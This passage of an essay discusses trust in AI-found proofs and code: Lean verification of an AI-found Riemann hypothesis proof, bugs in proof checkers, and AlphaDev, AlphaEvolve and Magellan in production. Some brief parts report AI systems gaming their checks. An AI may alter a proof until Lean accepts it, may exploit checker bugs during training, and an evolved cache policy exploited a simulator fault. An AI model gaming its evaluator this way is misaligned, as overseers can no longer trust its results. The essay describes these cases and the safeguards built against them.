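The formal statement may also be correct but weaker than the paper's claim. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result.

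Checking a statement can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the company Axiom has produced a formal proof of it. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the list's most irregular groups. He considers the fact that the statement has been proved the best evidence that it is right. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, and then the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad.

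People who want a proof to succeed may also choose the formal statement to be proved. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started in the Lean community's chat, Buzzard pointed out that AI teams could try several formal versions of an olympiad problem until their system made progress on one. Having other people write the statement in advance avoids this.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes a different objection, that a Lean proof need not follow the written proof it supposedly checks, since an AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the company's written proof.

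If the formal statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a gap. But readers who rely on the written version to learn why the theorem is true could be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

### Faults in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker.

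Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the disproof depended on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to examine part of a definition. Nanoda did examine that part, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug, which let the bad expression through. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

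In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, compares relying on an independent checker to towing a spare car that also fails to start. He says he knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some examples. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the AI found. These examples largely answer Paulson's factual point, although they turned up in a deliberate search rather than in proofs that somebody wanted to publish. They also show why people need to keep both programs up to date.

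Lean's developers then proved a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The argument is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause errors, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

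They were guarding against deliberate cheating as well as accidents. Joseph Myers had warned in the 2025 discussion that AI systems can discover bugs in whatever process checks their proofs during training. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. People write the statement in a trusted file. The tool then checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including every definition, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen checkers accept it.

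The danger may be mostly theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But the precautions are automatic, so they take little effort. They still depend on Lean's logic being sound, on the tools that run the check, and on the checkers not all sharing the same bug. They also can't establish whether the trusted file states the intended theorem.

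### The debate since the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first faced this problem on a large scale in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the proof to checking nearly 2,000 configurations, which took a computer about 1,200 hours, and no person could go through all those calculations by hand.

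The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this result meant changing the idea of proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, whereas trusting the computer's part of this one is more like trusting an experiment. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who at first gives ordinary proofs and later just says that he has verified his results. If Martians came to accept "Simon says" as an argument, Tymoczko asked, how would that differ from accepting "the computer says"?

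Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is a way of checking whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. A better way of checking would leave the idea of proof unchanged. Formal proofs strengthen this reply because they lay out every step, and sceptics can write their own program to check them, whereas Simon offers only his word.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and simplifying its proof and by using the theorem in other work. They thought formal proofs that a program is correct could never earn the same confidence, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to treat this way.

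Later developments have partly answered the objections of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. A program can check proofs that are too tedious for people to read, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. But they were right that trust is partly social. People now discuss and retest the statement and the checking programs instead of going through the proof, as they once would have.

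In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medal winner William Thurston argued that people objected to the proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. In the 1970s, he had proved theorems about foliations, which divide spaces into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians soon left the field. He came to think that they, too, had wanted a shared understanding of the subject more than a list of answers.

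Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture removed the remaining doubt about it, but did not make the argument any easier to follow. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computation. After years of work, the referees were 99% certain that it was right, but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which finished in 2014. The work took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines of formal proof, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

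Formalization has since become much faster. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. It is now easier to be certain that a proof is correct, but people still need time to understand it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it hastily and badly could cause lasting damage.

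### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Alpöge released it only as Lean code because, as Torres reports, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

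The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's four questions and certified the proof as correct. The first question was unusually easy to answer because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll had described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had adjusted it to suit this proof.

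Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matched Mathlib's. Several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy containing only the proof, so hidden commands in the original code could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, a check that would have exposed any tampering with the library. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors.

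The same day, Ravi Vakil posted a human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. People could read its 940 pages, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a sixth as many as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, though it can also use Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all of them accepted it. Another edition, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. The more readable version of FunSearch's function for admissible sets is also longer.

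### What people understand of the proof so far

Mathematicians can already describe the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. The proof shows that a certain combination of sums over the primes never rises much above √x, for every x in some range between Y and Y³ᐟ². Such ranges exist however large Y has to be.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums rise higher than this somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists.
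3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The second and third stages use familiar kinds of argument, and people have checked them separately in Lean, assuming the first stage holds. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. It builds chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and combines them with tools from several other parts of number theory.

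The day after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the case of the zeta function, written with the help of several AI models. By November 22 it had grown to 265 pages. It shows in classical language how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main estimate. Lean has checked the whole argument, but the human-readable guide only reduces that estimate, the hardest part, to 13 hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them.

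According to Torres's summary, Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof. Pass isolated and generalized the main trick in OpenAI's first proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication within four weeks, but that trick fits in a paragraph, and the Riemann proof draws on far more existing theory.

### When knowing why matters

People can often use a theorem without knowing why it is true. One test for prime numbers, based on work by Gary Miller and Eric Bach, tries every whole number up to about 2(ln n)² as a possible witness that n is not prime. For a 300-digit number, that is about 950,000 candidates. The proof that these candidates are always enough assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof removes that assumption. A programmer who runs the test gains nothing by reading the proof's 17 million lines.

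A certificate covers only the statement in the file. To get further results by adapting the argument to other functions, mathematicians need to know which parts depend on special properties of the original functions. FunSearch's users found their largest admissible sets only after noticing the symmetry of a smaller one, and people turned AlphaTensor's skew-symmetric schemes into a general method only after they saw the pattern.

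Understanding can also make up for a weak check. Once Lean's checkers have accepted a proof, understanding it adds little certainty that the theorem is true. But a benchmark or a simulation covers only some conditions, and an explanation helps people judge what will happen in the others. Herrmann and Pallez's account of the bin-packing rules shows why a rule tuned to one range of item sizes can fail on another. Thompson had no full explanation of how his evolved circuit worked, so he could find out when it would fail only by testing it.

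## Putting machine-found code into production

Programmers who adopt a machine-found routine have to check that it is correct, fit it into a larger program, make sure it doesn't slow down other uses, and repair it when something around it changes. AlphaDev's sorting routines are the best example because they went into LLVM, an open-source project whose developers maintain compilers and a widely used C++ library and discuss changes in public.

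### From processor instructions to C++

AlphaDev's routines were lists of x86 instructions, which run on only one family of processors. Mankowitz and Michi explain that the team worked out what the instructions did and rewrote the routines in C++, which also compiles for ARM and other processors.

The C++ translation uses expressions of the form "if r is true take x, otherwise take y" and leaves the compiler to decide whether to turn them into conditional moves or branches. In *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, Google engineer Kutenin (2022) counts 43 instructions in the compiled routine for five items. That is one more than in AlphaDev's own version, but LLVM got a portable routine that C++ programmers can read. Kutenin also attributes most of the speedup to the lack of branches.

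### The public review

Marco Gelmi of the AlphaDev team submitted the sorting code in January 2022, more than 16 months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaDev. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022), he told reviewers that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. He reported that they sorted random whole numbers faster on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

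Nikolas Klauser, one of the reviewers, noticed poor results for lists of four. Gelmi replied that these came from tests that repeatedly sort the same ordering, which lets the processor predict every branch in the old code. On random lists of four, the new code did very well.

Klauser also asked why the code handled only whole numbers. Gelmi extended it to decimal numbers after running more benchmarks. He then tried optional<int>, a type that holds either a whole number or nothing. He found no real gain on an Intel processor, and on ARM, lists of four and five items took about 14% longer to sort. He thought the compiler was not producing conditional moves for this type, so the team left it out.

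C++ programmers can write their own comparators, the functions that decide which of two items comes first. LLVM's older code needs about 7.7 comparisons on average to sort five different items in random order, while the branchless routine always makes nine. The extra comparisons take almost no time for plain numbers, but a custom comparator might have to look up each item in another table. Arthur O'Dwyer, another reviewer, asked the harder question of whether the new code would slow such programs down, and Gelmi's team was fairly certain that it would.

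The team had assumed that people who sort plain numbers rarely use complicated comparators. Louis Dionne, who maintains the library, pointed out that the code would be slower when they did. He suggested using the code only with simple built-in comparators such as "less than", and the team agreed.

Dionne also found that the library's existing sorting tests checked only whether the output was in order, not whether it contained the same items as the input, so Gelmi added that check. The C++ helper function for AlphaDev's swap move shows why this matters. It assumes that the last two of its three items are already in order. Given 2, 2, 1, which breaks that assumption, it returns 2, 2, 2. The old tests would accept this result because it is in order, even though the 1 has disappeared. A comment above the function states the assumption.

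In April, Dionne accepted the patch and called it "a no-brainer" now that it applied only where the library's developers knew it would help. Much of the review had been about where the routines should run and how to test them, which the search had not covered.

### What has become of the sorting code

Replacing one correct routine with another can break programs. C++'s standard sort does not guarantee the order of tied items, but programmers come to depend on the order they happen to get. When Google prepared to change its whole sorting function, Kutenin and his colleagues found a couple of thousand tests that depended on such details, and fixing them took about a year. AlphaDev's routines largely avoid this problem because they sort only plain numbers, and two equal whole numbers are identical.

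A human-designed change to the same function probably saved more time. Nilay Vaish's *Modify std::sort* (2022) used a published method called BlockQuickSort to remove branches from the step that splits a long list, and reported up to 50% better performance. Kutenin recalls in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024) an improvement of 10% to 15% across Google's computers when the company introduced branch-free splitting. By comparison, AlphaDev's routines had made long sorts about 1.7% faster.

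The library's developers have kept changing the code around AlphaDev's routines. In August 2024, Klauser simplified the sorting code, including the condition that decides when the branchless routines run. Christopher Di Bella soon reported that sorting small collections, such as those with 300 items or fewer, had become about 20% slower. Alexander Kornienko put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the processor platform. He also measured speedups of 1.3 to 2 times on lists of more than 5,000 items, but his team did not benefit because its software sorts shorter lists.

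Dionne withdrew the change in September. Klauser restored it in October because it also fixed an earlier slowdown on long lists, which Kutenin says his team had missed the year before. A June 2023 rewrite of the library's "less than" comparator probably caused that slowdown, because the condition for using branchless code depended on the comparator's name. If so, many ordinary calls stopped using AlphaDev's routines in the same month that Google DeepMind announced them. The lists were still sorted correctly, so no correctness test would have failed.

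LLVM's source code from January 2025 still contains the swap move in the routines for three and five items.

### The hashing routine in Abseil

AlphaDev also produced a hash function for Abseil, Google's open-source collection of C++ code. A hash function turns data, such as a username, into a number that a program uses to find the data quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev's version is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. They estimated in 2023 that computers were running it trillions of times a day. Both figures come only from Google.

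Hashing is harder to check than sorting. A 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to test, and no single right output to compare with. A hash function has to return the same number each time for the same data and spread different data widely, so a fast version that sends too many inputs to the same number would not be worth using. The public account gives the new function's speed but not how evenly it spreads its outputs.

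### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve's production code is mostly private. All the results in this table are Google's own, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the company's workloads and chips.

| Component | Reported result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling rule | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation of past workloads, then measurements in production |
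| Matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster on average, 1% off Gemini's training time | Timing on matrix sizes kept out of the search |
| Attention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then expert review |
| Arithmetic circuit for a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification of the circuit's function and review by its designers |

The scheduling rule helps decide which machine should run each job. A machine with no free processor capacity can't accept another job, so any memory it has left sits idle. Novikov and colleagues evolved a short function that compares the share of a machine's free processor capacity a job would use with the share of its free memory. It favours machines where the two shares are similar, so fewer machines are left with much more of one resource than the other.

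The engineers preferred this rule to deep reinforcement learning partly because it was easier to read. According to Novikov and colleagues, it also performed better, so Google did not have to sacrifice efficiency for readability. A scheduler affects nearly everything in a data centre, and when it puts a job on the wrong machine, an engineer can calculate the rule's score by hand.

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on an accelerator chip. A kernel that multiplies large matrices splits them into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the block sizes. If all of the 1% saving in training time comes from this kernel, the kernel must account for about a twentieth of training time.

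A poor scheduling rule or block size normally does nothing worse than waste time or capacity. For example, a matrix product is the same, apart from rounding, however a program divides up the work. Code that nobody fully understands is therefore well suited to making these decisions.

The attention kernel and the arithmetic circuit are riskier, because a mistake could produce wrong answers. Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's compiler-optimized instructions, which people rarely edit by hand. Random tests compared the new version with the old one throughout the search, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

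AlphaEvolve wrote its change to the TPU circuit in Verilog, the language that hardware engineers use, so the circuit's designers could review it in the usual way. Conventional design software later found the same improvement independently.

### The May 2026 update

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. He did not explain the circuit. It may be the one from 2025, in which AlphaEvolve simply removed unneeded bits, according to the published description. Without seeing the design, nobody outside Google can tell whether it is unhuman or just unexpected.

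The update also covers Spanner, one of Google's databases. Spanner writes new data to separate files and merges them later, so it can write the same data several times. "Write amplification" is the amount written divided by the amount users asked to store. AlphaEvolve changed the rules for merging files and reduced write amplification by 20%. For example, if storing 1 GB used to cause 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB. The 20% figure also comes only from Google.

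### Magellan's compiler rules

Compilers show more clearly what evolved production code looks like. A compiler often has to decide whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Copying a large function into many places makes a program bigger. But if only one place calls the function, the compiler can copy it there and delete the original.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write rules that decide which function calls LLVM inlines. The search started from a rule that never inlines anything. The evaluator rebuilt the compiler with each new rule, used it to compile a large Google search program, and measured the size of the compiled program. The compiler checks separately whether each inlining is allowed, so a bad rule can make the program large or slow but not incorrect.

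The best rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's handwritten version. Its main idea is easy to follow. It inlines functions that have only one caller, and favours functions that only read data, because the compiler can often simplify these further after copying them. LLVM's own rule is designed to save space mainly by inlining less.

Comparing the rules by length favors the evolved one, because it only has to make programs small, while LLVM's also has to make them fast. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a rule with both goals would be as short. They evolved a separate rule for speed, but this took much more work. One language model's best rule still made programs 2.4% slower than LLVM's did. A stronger model starting from scratch did no better than match LLVM's rule. It beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when it started from the first model's best rule.

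Magellan's evolved rule can also be compared directly with a neural network that Google already used for the same decision. Chen and colleagues say in slides from 2025 that such networks had worked in Android apps and mobile Chrome. Across more than ten of Google's own programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average and the network by 8.52%. The network was about two years old, so a newly trained one might have closed the gap. Even so, the readable rule performed at least as well here and is easier to add to a compiler.

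### ArchAgent's cache policies

Readable code can still behave in ways that its readers miss. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When the cache is full, a replacement policy chooses what to remove. In *ArchAgent* (2026), Gupta and colleagues used a system built on AlphaEvolve to design new policies. In two days and without human help, the system produced a policy that let the processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than it did with the earlier policy used for comparison.

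Computer Architecture Today, a blog for processor designers, describes two other policies. One, Policy31, accounts for how intensively programs use each piece of data. The researchers could inspect this mechanism and test its features one at a time.

The other, Policy12, appeared to beat the best earlier policy but had exploited a fault in the simulator. It skipped some writes to the cache, which the simulator did not support. A check in the simulator was supposed to stop any policy that tried this, but the faster builds used for long experiments leave out such checks. Reading Policy12 alone would not have exposed the problem, because the code's effect depended on how the simulator was compiled. A reviewer therefore needs to understand the evaluator as well as the code it scored.

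### Who maintains the code

Any C++ programmer can try to debug AlphaDev's sorting routines or Magellan's inlining rule without knowing how the search worked. A mistake in a neural network is harder to find, and fixing it usually means collecting examples and training again. But a maintainer also needs to know what a routine assumes, and a search does not have to record that. For the swap move, people wrote the comment that states the assumption and the test that can catch a violation.

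Changes in hardware or workloads can erase the code's advantage even though it stays correct. Magellan's designers prepared for this by having the language model write a rule's logic and leave the thresholds for a conventional tuning program to set. If a new processor makes inlining less beneficial, engineers can retune the thresholds before they consider a new search. The designers also tested one rule on four monthly versions of a program, and it reduced the size of each by 5.75% to 5.95%. Four months is a short test for a compiler rule, which may stay in use for years.

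Engineers can also rerun the whole search, but only if they have kept the evaluator and its test programs. These also need to be kept up to date, because a search scored on last year's workload will produce a rule suited to that workload. Kutenin warns that small benchmarks can mislead because their data is already in fast memory.

Sometimes the best choice is a simpler rule that performs slightly worse. Magellan found an extreme example in register allocation, where a compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers. LLVM uses an elaborate formula to decide which values to consider first. The evolved rule gives every value the same priority and performed only 0.15% worse on a large search program. Chen and colleagues count this as matching the human rule. For a small project, deleting the formula might well be worth the 0.15% loss. A company with Google's computing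 bill might keep the formula, since Google valued a scheduling rule that recovered only 0.7% of its computing resources.

The balance is different for a chip because engineers can't rewrite a circuit once it is in silicon, whereas they can remove a bad sorting routine in the next software release. A counterintuitive circuit may still be acceptable if they can verify its function completely before manufacture, since nobody will need to edit that copy later. But the designers of the next chip will need to know which of the circuit's oddities matter when they decide whether to reuse it.
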